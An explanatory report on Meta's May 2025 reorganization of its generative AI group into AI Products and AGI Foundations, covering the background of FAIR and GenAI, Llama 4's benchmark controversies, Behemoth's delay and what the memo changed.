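# Meta's May 2025 split of its generative AI group into AI Products and AGI Foundations

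## How Meta organized its AI work before May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, split its generative AI group into two units. AI Products took charge of the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Meta's apps. AGI Foundations took charge of Llama, Meta's family of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reports that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, set out the change in a memo to staff.

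The generative AI group that Cox divided, known as GenAI, was 27 months old. Meta had created it because researchers in one part of the company developed AI that product teams in another part had to turn into something people use. Meta has repeatedly cited this difficulty when explaining its reorganizations.

### FAIR and the GenAI group

Meta's older AI organization is FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research and originally for Facebook AI Research. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) traces it to 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, picked the New York University professor Yann LeCun to run a new laboratory. LeCun's first question about the job was whether the company would open-source the lab's work. He stepped down as director in 2018 and stayed on as chief AI scientist. For most of its history, FAIR did long-term research that was not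 aimed at building a consumer chatbot, and Meta used AI mainly behind the scenes, to recommend posts and moderate content.

FAIR also made the first Llama. In November 2022 the lab released a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and scientists quickly found that it cited papers that did not exist. Meta's researchers shut the demo down after three days. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. FAIR's researchers spent that winter working on the Llama models, spelled LLaMA at the time, and in February 2023 Meta offered them for noncommercial use to researchers who applied for access. The full models leaked online within weeks.

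About a dozen people at FAIR's Paris office made the first Llama, and the GenAI product organization made Llama 2, 3 and 4, according to a November 2025 post by LeCun reported in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). LeCun posted this long after the events, but Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, had already credited Llama 2 to the GenAI team.

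GenAI took some of its first staff from FAIR, and FAIR's leaders had a say in decisions about GenAI's models. When Meta's executives argued in 2023 over whether to release Llama 2 openly, LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the vice president who led FAIR, pressed for release, while others worried about lost revenue and legal liability. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun and Pineau, and Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use.

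By late 2024, according to Goldman, Llama powered the Meta AI assistant, Meta's text tools for advertisers, the conversational assistant in its Ray-Ban glasses, and AI Studio, where users make their own chatbots. GenAI was therefore responsible both for a model that competed with OpenAI's and Google's and for consumer features across several apps.

### Reorganizations from 2022 to 2024

Until mid-2022, a central organization under Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI, included FAIR and much of the company's applied AI work. Meta broke it up on 2 June 2022. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in a company post that centralization had given Meta leverage in some areas but had made it hard to build AI deeply into products (Meta, 2022). Central teams could develop a technique, but product teams could still fail to cover "the last mile." Meta therefore gave the product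 groups ownership of AI systems, on condition that they also invest in advancing the technology, not just maintain existing systems.

The teams that worked on recommendations, advertising, commerce and user protection moved to product engineering. FAIR moved to Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, with its research mission unchanged. The Responsible AI team, which worked to prevent harm from Meta's AI, joined the Social Impact team. Pesenti, who had helped design the new structure, left the company that month, and Pineau took charge of a new group of AI leaders from across Meta who would review its progress. According to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022), product teams were already doing a growing share of the machine-learning work before the change.

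ChatGPT appeared six months later, and Meta reversed course for generative AI. On 27 February 2023, Zuckerberg announced "a new top-level product group" that would "turbocharge our work in this area" (Axios, *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*, 2023). Ahmad Al-Dahle led the group, called GenAI, and reported directly to Cox. According to Barinka's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (2023), it began with dozens of employees from teams scattered around the company. The 2022 dispersal had presumably scattered them further.

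Meta's researchers had language and image models, but this time the problem was that the company had been slower and more cautious than Microsoft and Google about putting such models into products. In his post, Zuckerberg promised creative tools first and "AI personas" later, and mentioned experiments with chat in WhatsApp and Messenger and with image filters on Instagram. By September 2023 the group had launched a set of chatbots with celebrity personas.

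The generative AI group grew quickly in a year when Meta was cutting staff elsewhere. Varnham O'Regan and Huang, in *The Key People Driving Meta's Generative AI Work*, found from internal data that 551 people reported up to Al-Dahle through six direct reports. Al-Dahle later told Goldman that he had "a big remit" to develop leading models and "put them in product at record speed." In the 2025 memo, Meta gave those two jobs to separate units.

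In November 2023 most of the remaining Responsible AI staff moved into GenAI as well, and some went to the AI infrastructure unit. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), citing a report in The Information, said the purpose was to shift resources to generative AI. This was the team's second move in 17 months, and layoffs earlier in the year had already shrunk it, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the team's members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use," according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. The move put most of the people who had worked on preventing harm in the organization with the strongest instructions to ship quickly.

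The 2022 dispersal had put FAIR in Reality Labs, so it still reported, awkwardly, to Bosworth, while the group building Llama reported to Cox. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR to Cox. "We're bringing our two major AI research efforts (FAIR and GenAI) closer together," he wrote in an Instagram post quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*.

For *Inside Meta's big AI reorg*, Heath obtained Cox's internal note and asked Zuckerberg about the reasons for the move. Zuckerberg said that he, Cox and Bosworth had been discussing how to align the research roadmaps, and that Bosworth had proposed the move so that questions would no longer have to go up through two executives. In his note, Cox promised a more coherent research plan and a single process for legal and policy questions, "with Llama becoming the primary launch vehicle for progress towards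 AGI." Meta also had a recruiting motive. Kahn pointed to Zuckerberg's remark that many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems, which made it useful for Meta to talk about "general intelligence."

This change was less than a merger, though some coverage called it one and Kahn compared it with Google's decision to combine its Brain and DeepMind laboratories. Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta was taking its two main labs and "bringing them adjacent," and that he did not expect the change to feel very different. Al-Dahle had reported to Cox from the start, so only FAIR's place in the reporting structure changed, and ten months later the heads of FAIR and GenAI still reported to Cox separately. Zuckerberg gave FAIR the task of developing AGI, as Goldman reported, although the company preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence." But the unit with AGI in its name in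 2025 came out of GenAI.

### Cox, Al-Dahle, Hayes and Frenkel

Cox had been at the company by far the longest. He joined in 2005 as its thirteenth software engineer, helped build the first News Feed and became chief product officer in 2014, according to his official Meta biography, *Chris Cox*. After January 2024 he oversaw FAIR and GenAI along with Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, so the people building the models and the people running the apps had the same boss well before the split.

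Al-Dahle had led GenAI since its creation. He joined Meta in April 2020 after 16 years at Apple, and first worked on products for the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for shared virtual worlds.

Connor Hayes, who would run AI Products after the split, was vice president of product for generative AI. He had joined Facebook in 2011, held product roles at Meta and Instagram, and was on the team that built the first version of Threads, according to Axios' *Meta names Connor Hayes head of Threads* (2025). By July 2025 he had held the generative AI post for about two and a half years, according to MediaPost's *As Threads Grows, Meta Names New Leader*, so he would have started around the time the group began.

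Amir Frenkel's position just before the split is less clear. UploadVR reported that he joined Facebook in November 2016 as a director of engineering and then became head of computer vision at Oculus, its virtual-reality business. He had previously run wearables engineering at Google and worked at Lab126, an Amazon unit. PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts* gives his title just before the split as "Vice President of GenAI," while Washington Examiner's *Meta reorganizes AI team into two new entities* gives "Engineering and Product Vice President." Only the first title places him in the group whose models he was about to help lead. Axios reported that Meta had brought in some leaders from other parts of the company but did not name them, so Frenkel may or may not have been one.

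### The departure of the first Llama's authors, and of Pineau

In May 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing the first Llama model still worked at Meta: Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar. The count comes from Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, which used the researchers' LinkedIn profiles. The 11 who had left had spent more than five years at Meta on average. Five of them went to Mistral, a Paris company that releases open models in competition with Llama. Two of those five, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-founded it. The others went to companies and labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

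These departures were from the team behind the original LLaMA paper, which came from FAIR, while GenAI built every later version. The headline's phrase "Llama AI team" could suggest the team behind Meta's current models, but McKay, in *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*, wrote more carefully that 78% of the "original Llama research team" had gone. On Business Insider's list, eight of the 11 left during 2023, seven of them before Llama 2 came out that July. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* cited a 2023 Wall Street Journal count of six LLaMA authors who had left or were about to, along with eight of the 19 authors on the paper for OPT, another Meta language model. Most of the departures were therefore old by May 2025, and Meta had trained and released three generations of Llama since they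 began.

The loss may still have done harm. Some of the paper's authors stayed through the work on Llama 3, and since GenAI recruited from FAIR, a few may have carried what they knew into the later models before they left. We can't tell how many from the list of names. Other people left too. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) mentions three AI researchers who left to found Yutori, a startup that works on AI agents, and Damien Sereni, who had led the team responsible for PyTorch, a software framework that underlies most leading language models. These departures are better evidence of a wider retention problem, though they are also weak evidence of how many of Llama 4's developers had left.

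Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave Meta at the end of May, after eight years at the company. In a post quoted in Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), she said she wanted to make room for others as Meta entered a new phase. That article, by the Associated Press, reports that she had been director since 2023. Business Insider reported that she led FAIR for all eight years, but it probably confused her time at Meta with her time in charge, since Meta's June 2022 announcement named her as one of three leaders, alongside LeCun and Antoine Bordes.

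Her successor, Robert Fergus, had helped found FAIR and returned to Meta in May after five years at Google DeepMind. LeCun told Fortune in April that the departures from FAIR did not mean the lab was "dying a slow death." He called them a "new beginning" and said FAIR would refocus on its long-term goal of advanced machine intelligence. By then GenAI was responsible for Llama, and it released the first Llama 4 models, also in April.

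## Llama 4's reception and the delay of Behemoth

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025, after months of raising expectations for it. In January Zuckerberg had told investors that Llama 3 had aimed to make open models, which anyone can download, competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open model that drew wide attention. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* cites a report in The Information that Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of the company's own expectations. Asked on Threads why Meta released the model on a weekend, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready."

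### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced three models and offered two of them for download. All three are mixtures of experts, a design new to Llama in which a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. The memory such a model needs depends on its total parameters, the numbers it learned in training, while the computation needed to run it depends mostly on its active parameters, the ones it uses on any one token.

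| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status on 5 April 2025 | Meta's main claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released | Best multimodal model in its class; takes in up to 10 million tokens at once; fits on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released | Beats GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks; comparable to DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding |
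| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still training | Beats GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and math benchmarks |

Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth, training the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's outputs, while Behemoth was still in training. If Meta had already used Behemoth this way by April 2025, its development can't have begun in June 2025, as some later accounts say. In his January statement, Zuckerberg also mentioned a "larger model" that was looking good.

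Meta claimed that Behemoth led only among models that don't reason, meaning they don't work through a problem at length before answering. An early version trailed three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had no reasoning model of its own to release. Zuckerberg said in April that news of one would come "in the next month," according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*, but by the end of April he said only that it would come out "at some point."

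### The LMArena score

Users of LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, write a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to compute a rating for each model, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Meta's announcement reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which placed it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

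The version of Maverick on LMArena was different from the one people could download. Meta's fine print described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality," a detail TechCrunch reported first, according to The Verge. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who used to work at Meta, called the comparison "sneaky" and its results "fake" because Meta had built its marketing on a model it did not release. VentureBeat quotes him calling the released model "quite smart," with a reasonable tone, though he found the LMArena version juvenile and full of emojis.

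By 8 April LMArena had published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental Maverick came fifth, with 1307 points, in LMArena's "style control" ranking, which tries to correct for length and formatting.

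LMArena mildly criticized Meta in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the model it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena changed its policies and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

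The fall of 30 places overstates the difference between the two Mavericks, since neighboring models often had only marginally different scores and Anthropic's well-regarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked low. But the difference was real. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so Meta's tuning had probably done more than make the answers longer and better formatted.

The Verge wrote that Meta's submission was not explicitly against LMArena's rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* agreed, and noted that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But a few weeks later, LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which the experimental Maverick was not. Either LMArena had failed to apply its own policy or it had expected Meta to release the model.

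Meta's first reply did not address the mismatch. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena." Zuckerberg was more direct on 29 April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* that Maverick was now 35th. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top," and that the released version had no such tuning. He argued that many benchmarks are easy to game, that optimizing too much for them had led Meta astray, and that the company now judged its models by their value to users of the Meta AI assistant. His position is reasonable, but Meta had put the LMArena score near the top of its announcement 24 days earlier.

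Meta had also tested many versions on LMArena before it chose one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models there in a single month before Llama 4's release. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates a company's rating, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. LMArena replied that any developer may test privately and that the effect is small. It said the boost is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, 11 points means winning about 52% of matchups against an otherwise equal model.

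Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. But Maverick's result can be explained without luck. Private testing also gave Meta feedback from voters on many versions, so it could learn which kind of answer they liked, and nobody could download the version it entered.

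### The accusation of training on test sets

A more serious accusation spread at the same time, from an anonymous post on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum. The poster, who claimed to work in the GenAI group, wrote that Llama 4 had done poorly in internal tests and that the company's leadership had suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into the last stage of training to produce a "presentable" result. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions, so a model that has trained on them can score well without being any more capable.

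The author also claimed to have resigned over the practice and to have asked Meta to leave their name off Llama 4's technical report, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The author added that Meta's vice president of AI had reportedly resigned for the same reason. If this meant Pineau, whose departure had become public days earlier, the claim fits the facts badly, because she ran FAIR rather than GenAI and, as VentureBeat noted, promoted Llama 4 the weekend it was released. Nobody had verified the post, and many readers doubted it was authentic.

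Al-Dahle, who led GenAI, denied on X that Meta had trained the models on test sets: "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on the companies hosting the models, which needed several days to get their software working properly. His denial did not cover the separate accusation about the LMArena submission, which Meta had disclosed. When Meta released a model called Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Fortune (2026) brought up the old claims of manipulated tests and quoted his denial again.

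Independent tests suggest that the released models were decent but not leading. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 the research group was tracking at the time of release. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Maverick 49 points on its combined index, behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53 but ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found it cheap to run. The company soon raised Scout's score from 36 to 43, after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in a format it had marked wrong. Some of the early disappointment was therefore due to how the tests were scored, though Maverick gained only one point from the change.

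The models did much worse on long texts. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow a complicated plot. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta had advertised Scout as able to handle 10 million tokens, but had trained it on texts of at most 256,000 tokens and relied on it to generalize to longer ones.

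### The Wall Street Journal report of 15 May

Behemoth was supposed to be Meta's answer to such criticism. On the 29 April podcast, Zuckerberg said it was "coming up" and would be Meta's first model at the frontier. He also said it was so large that Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, and that the company was still working out how ordinary developers could use it.

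On 15 May, 16 days after the interview appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth. Meta had planned to release it in April, then in June, and now expected to release it in the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and people inside the company had begun to question the direction of its AI spending. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) summarizes the report and puts Meta's planned capital spending for the year at about $72 billion, most of it for AI.

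According to the Journal, senior executives were frustrated with the team that built the Llama 4 models and blamed it for the lack of progress on Behemoth. They were considering "significant management changes" to the AI product group, presumably GenAI, which Zuckerberg had set up as a product group in 2023.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Meta did not comment. As Nusca points out, Meta had never publicly committed to a release date, so the delays were against internal targets that outsiders could not check. Meta's public statements fit the report, however, and Behemoth did not come out in June. The sources also mentioned management changes before any had happened, so they could not have been explaining the reorganization with hindsight. Cox sent his memo 12 days after the report, which makes a connection likely, but the timing alone can't show that Behemoth's delay caused the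 split, or that the split was the change the sources had in mind. Nusca also notes that Meta's rivals were having trouble improving their largest models, so executives may have been blaming the team for difficulties common across the industry.

### SemiAnalysis on what went wrong in training

The most detailed technical explanation came on 11 July from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame two design choices, the training data and the way Meta managed its experiments. (The first of them is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.)

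One of the design choices was chunked attention. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. If the model can draw on all earlier tokens, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Chunked attention reduces this work by dividing the text into fixed-length blocks and limiting the model to earlier tokens in the same block. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, the model could use the previous 999 tokens when processing token 1,000, but none when processing token 1,001.

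Some of Behemoth's layers still had access to the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was not enough. A model that reasons step by step writes long chains of text, and once a chain runs past the end of a block, the model can lose track of how the chain began. Other developers use a sliding window, which moves forward one token at a time and so has no sharp boundaries. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem early.

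The other choice concerned how the model assigns tokens to experts, a job done by a component called the router. In token choice routing, the router picks the best expert or experts for each token. Every token gets the same amount of processing, but some experts can become popular while others learn little. Expert choice routing reverses this and picks a fixed number of tokens for each expert. If *T* is the number of tokens, *E* the number of experts and *K* the average number of experts per token, each expert receives

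*N* = *K* × *T* / *E*

tokens. With 1,600 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token on average, each expert gets exactly 100. This keeps all the experts, and the chips they run on, equally busy. But several experts may pick the same token, and others may then go without. It also works poorly when the model is in use, because a model writes one token at a time, so the experts have few tokens to choose from and can't look ahead. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched from expert choice to token choice partway through training. Such a switch is normal, they write, but this one left Behemoth worse than if Meta had used token choice throughout.

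They say that Meta also switched partway through from public data collections such as Common Crawl to pages gathered by its own web crawler, and then had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates. They estimate that Behemoth needed "3-4x order of magnitude" more tokens than the 15 trillion used for the largest Llama 3 model. Taken literally, that would be thousands of times more, so they probably mean three to four times, or 45 to 60 trillion. Meta said that Llama 4's training data as a whole contained more than 30 trillion tokens.

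Their last explanation concerns management. They write that the Llama 4 team had competing research directions and no leader who decided between them, and that it adopted some design changes without ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time to measure its effect. As a result, Meta scaled up choices it had not properly tested at a smaller size.

Patel and colleagues offer a plausible diagnosis as informed outsiders, but they introduce their list of causes with "we believe" and name no source for the technical claims. Meta's announcement supports some of the background. In it, Meta confirmed the mixture-of-experts design and described the post-training of Behemoth as a significant challenge that forced it to overhaul its methods. Meta also described token choice routing in Maverick, where each token goes to one of the 128 experts and to one that all tokens share,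 but did not mention a switch of routing or data in the middle of Behemoth's training. Maverick's and Scout's poor results on long texts fit the criticism of chunked attention, although Patel and colleagues think that the smaller models avoided some of Behemoth's flaws. Their point about leadership agrees with the Journal's report that executives blamed the team, but their account appeared two months after that report and may not be independent of it.

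### LeCun's account

In January 2026 LeCun, a senior figure who was leaving Meta after more than a decade, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit," which went further than anything Meta had said. The team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved," and then "sidelined the entire GenAI organization."

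As chief AI scientist, LeCun was in a position to hear what Meta's leaders thought of Llama 4, but he did not run the team that built it. He said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he may have learned about the benchmarks secondhand. He also had reasons to be critical. He was starting a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, on the premise that large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he complained in the same interview that Meta's product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over new research ideas.

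His remark about the benchmarks is easy to believe for LMArena, because Meta had disclosed using a special version of Maverick there. If he meant that Meta did the same on other benchmarks, his word is the only evidence. He did not say that Meta had trained on test sets, so the interview does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, although Slashdot presented it in a headline as confirmation of "benchmark manipulation" in general. Neither Slashdot nor The Decoder includes a response from Meta.

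LeCun's remarks about Zuckerberg are harder to check and matter more for the reorganization. On 29 April, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases. This is weak evidence against LeCun, because a chief executive is unlikely to criticize a new product in public. LeCun's account also fits the Journal's report of frustrated executives. But in the remarks that Slashdot and The Decoder quote, LeCun does not say when Zuckerberg sidelined GenAI. He could have meant the split in May or the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs a month later.

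## What the May 2025 memo changed

Axios saw the memo that Cox sent on 27 May, quoted one sentence of it and paraphrased the rest. The Information also reported on the reorganization. PYMNTS combined the two reports but added little to Axios' account beyond the leaders' titles and the aim to "streamline operations and clarify roles." Most other outlets repeated Axios, so the many articles about the split are based on very little direct evidence.

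### The two units

| Unit | Leaders | Responsibilities | What it took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Products | Connor Hayes | The Meta AI assistant, AI Studio, and AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | GenAI's consumer products |
| AGI Foundations | Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel | The Llama models, and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice | GenAI's model development, plus one multimedia team from FAIR |

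FAIR otherwise stayed separate. Axios did not name the multimedia team that moved or give its size.

Meta cut no jobs and lost no executives in the reorganization, but it was putting pressure on staff in other ways. In January, Zuckerberg had announced cuts of about 5% of the workforce, aimed at low performers. About a week before the memo, he asked leaders of teams of 150 or more to rate 15% to 20% of their people as low performers, up from a previous range of 12% to 15%, according to a Business Insider report that PYMNTS cites.

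The reports do not give a headcount for either unit or specify which one took over the text tools for advertisers or the Llama API, the service through which outside developers use the models. Axios also does not list the standalone Meta AI app, but EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI teams to speed up and refocus* and MediaPost's *Meta Splits Its AI Team Into Two Units* both assign it to AI Products. This placement makes sense because the app is another way to use the assistant.

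### Ownership and dependencies

Cox wrote that the new structure aimed to give each organization "more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies." Ownership here means that a team can make decisions about its work without asking other teams and is responsible for the results. A team has a dependency when it can't finish its work until another team delivers something. Cox wanted the units to spell out the dependencies that remained, presumably so that each knew what it had to deliver to the other.

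Some dependencies between the two teams had to remain. AI Products needed Llama to run the Meta AI assistant, and AGI Foundations relied on products it no longer controlled to reach users of Meta's apps.

Voice was one area where the units needed each other. The Meta AI app, launched at the end of April 2025, included a demo of full-duplex speech, which lets the assistant listen and talk at the same time. According to Euronews (2025), users could turn the demo on or off, it could not access the web, and Meta offered it only in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

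For example, if Meta wanted to turn this demo into the assistant's normal voice mode, AGI Foundations would have to train a better voice model, perhaps one that could look things up mid-conversation. AI Products would have to decide whether to switch voice on by default, where to launch it and how long users would wait for an answer.

The split would speed up the parts of this project that one unit could do alone. Hayes's teams could redesign the voice screen around the existing model without waiting for the model builders to schedule the work. Al-Dahle's and Frenkel's researchers could try a new training method without stopping to fix a feature in WhatsApp.

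Work that involved both units would probably take longer. For example, if a new model gave better answers but took two seconds to start speaking, compared with half a second for the old one, AI Products might want a smaller, faster model, while AGI Foundations might prefer to spend its time on reasoning. The units would also need the same chips, AGI Foundations to train the next model and AI Products to serve voice to users. Meta planned to have about 1.3 million of these chips by the end of 2025, but the reports don't cover how the two units were to share them.

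Making AI Products' dependence on AGI Foundations explicit would help up to a point. The units could agree in advance that, by a certain date, AGI Foundations would deliver a model that supports certain languages and responds within one second. Everyone would then know which unit had missed its target. But someone would still have to decide whether voice matters more than reasoning.

Before the split, Al-Dahle could have settled such a dispute because he ran the whole group. Afterwards, the decision would probably have gone to Cox, who oversaw both the AI organizations and the apps. However, the reports on the memo contain no procedure for resolving conflicts and no information about whom the three leaders reported to. If Cox made these decisions, some disagreements now went up to an executive with many other responsibilities. Meta had moved FAIR under Cox in January 2024 partly so that questions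 wouldn't have to go so far up.

### Why Meta split the group

According to Axios, Meta hoped that smaller teams would develop products faster and that the company would have more flexibility as it added technical leaders. Meta had also created GenAI in 2023 to move faster, but that time it brought model builders and product developers together instead of separating them. Both decisions can make sense because GenAI's situation had changed. In early 2023 it was small and needed to get generative AI into Meta's products at all. By 2025 it was much larger, and its product teams had plenty to do that did not require a new model.

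The aim of adding technical leaders is easier to connect to Cox's changes. GenAI had one head, while the two new units had three leaders between them. Meta had also moved in leaders from other parts of the company. More senior positions might have helped Meta recruit and keep people when, as Axios noted, researchers were leaving for Mistral and other rivals.

EMARKETER, a market research company, argued that separate budgets would let Meta track its AI spending, justify it to investors and slow one project without holding up the rest. This is a guess about what the structure would allow, since Axios does not mention budgets. MediaPost compared the split with Meta's division of Reality Labs a year earlier, which it said was meant to show investors how well the Ray-Ban glasses were doing. It thought the new split was meant to answer competition from other companies.

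Other outlets suggested that Meta was reacting to Llama 4. The Verge's *Meta splits its AI team to speed up rollouts* cited the Wall Street Journal's earlier report of frustrated executives and possible management changes, then added, "Now, Axios reports there have been changes." ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay* made the connection in its headline. The Decoder's *Meta is splitting its AI department into AI Products and AGI Foundations* mentioned Llama 4's weak performance only as background. McKay pointed to the departure of Llama researchers as well as Behemoth's delay.

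Axios did not name Llama 4 as a cause of the split, and none of these outlets cited anyone at Meta who did. They all inferred the connection from the same two reports, so their agreement is little further evidence for it.

The inference is still reasonable, because SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the group facing possible management changes as the one developing Behemoth, and Cox divided that group. But his changes were mild for a response to a failure. Nobody in charge of Llama 4 left, and Al-Dahle, who had led its development, kept responsibility for the Llama models. Cox may also have begun planning the split well before the Journal's report.

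Al-Dahle's new job has several possible explanations. He lost the assistant and the other consumer products, and he now shared control of the models with Frenkel. If Meta's leaders had lost confidence in him after Llama 4, they might have added a co-leader to limit his authority. They might also have wanted to help him by letting him spend all his time on the models and pairing him with Frenkel, who had years of experience managing engineers. Or Cox may simply have needed leaders for two units and chosen people who knew the work. Knowing how Al-Dahle and Frenkel divided their responsibilities would help distinguish these explanations, but the reports don't describe it.

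Executives could have split the group both because they wanted faster releases and because they were unhappy with Llama 4, since a weak model holds back the products that depend on it. Llama 4's problems probably influenced the decision, or at least its timing, but the evidence can't show how much.

Splitting the group was an indirect way to fix Llama, if that was the main purpose. In July, SemiAnalysis blamed Llama 4's problems partly on having no leader who could choose between competing research directions. Cox had put two people in charge of AGI Foundations, which could have made such choices harder unless they had a clear division of labor.

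The split also did not address a complaint from people who follow business software. Computerworld, as quoted by ETCentric, wrote that Meta lacked "both the sales infrastructure and compliance pedigree for regulated industries," in contrast to Microsoft and Google. Neither unit's published responsibilities included selling to businesses. Computerworld's *Meta splits AI division in two* said that to prove worthwhile, the reorganization still had to bring better models, fewer departures and more business customers.

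### The name "AGI Foundations"

Meta already had a laboratory for long-term research, FAIR, and Cox left it outside the new structure. But the name AGI Foundations also suggests work on distant goals, and EMARKETER interpreted it that way, describing the unit's work as "longer-term efforts" and writing that Meta was separating consumer products from "deep research."

Most of the work that Axios lists for AGI Foundations was much closer to Meta's products. Llama already powered the assistant, people could already try the voice demo, and Meta's rivals had already released reasoning features. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, from August 2025, describes the unit as having worked on "generative AI products and research." This fits its responsibilities better, but doesn't clearly distinguish AGI Foundations from AI Products.

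"Foundations" probably refers to "foundation models," a common term for large models that developers can adapt to many uses. In a 30 June memo listing Meta's AI teams, Zuckerberg left out "AGI" and wrote "our foundations, product, and FAIR teams," according to Fortune (2025).

The "AGI" in the unit's name matched what Cox wrote in January 2024, that Llama was the main vehicle for Meta's progress toward AGI. It may also have helped with recruiting, since Fortune (2024) had interpreted Zuckerberg's announcement that month as an appeal to researchers. No report gives Meta's reasons for choosing the name, and the name is not evidence that the unit was close to building AGI.

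### Safety and release decisions

Axios does not mention safety in its report on the memo or say who would decide whether to release a new Llama model. Most of Meta's Responsible AI staff had moved into GenAI in 2023, but none of the reports on the split say which unit they joined or whether they stayed together.

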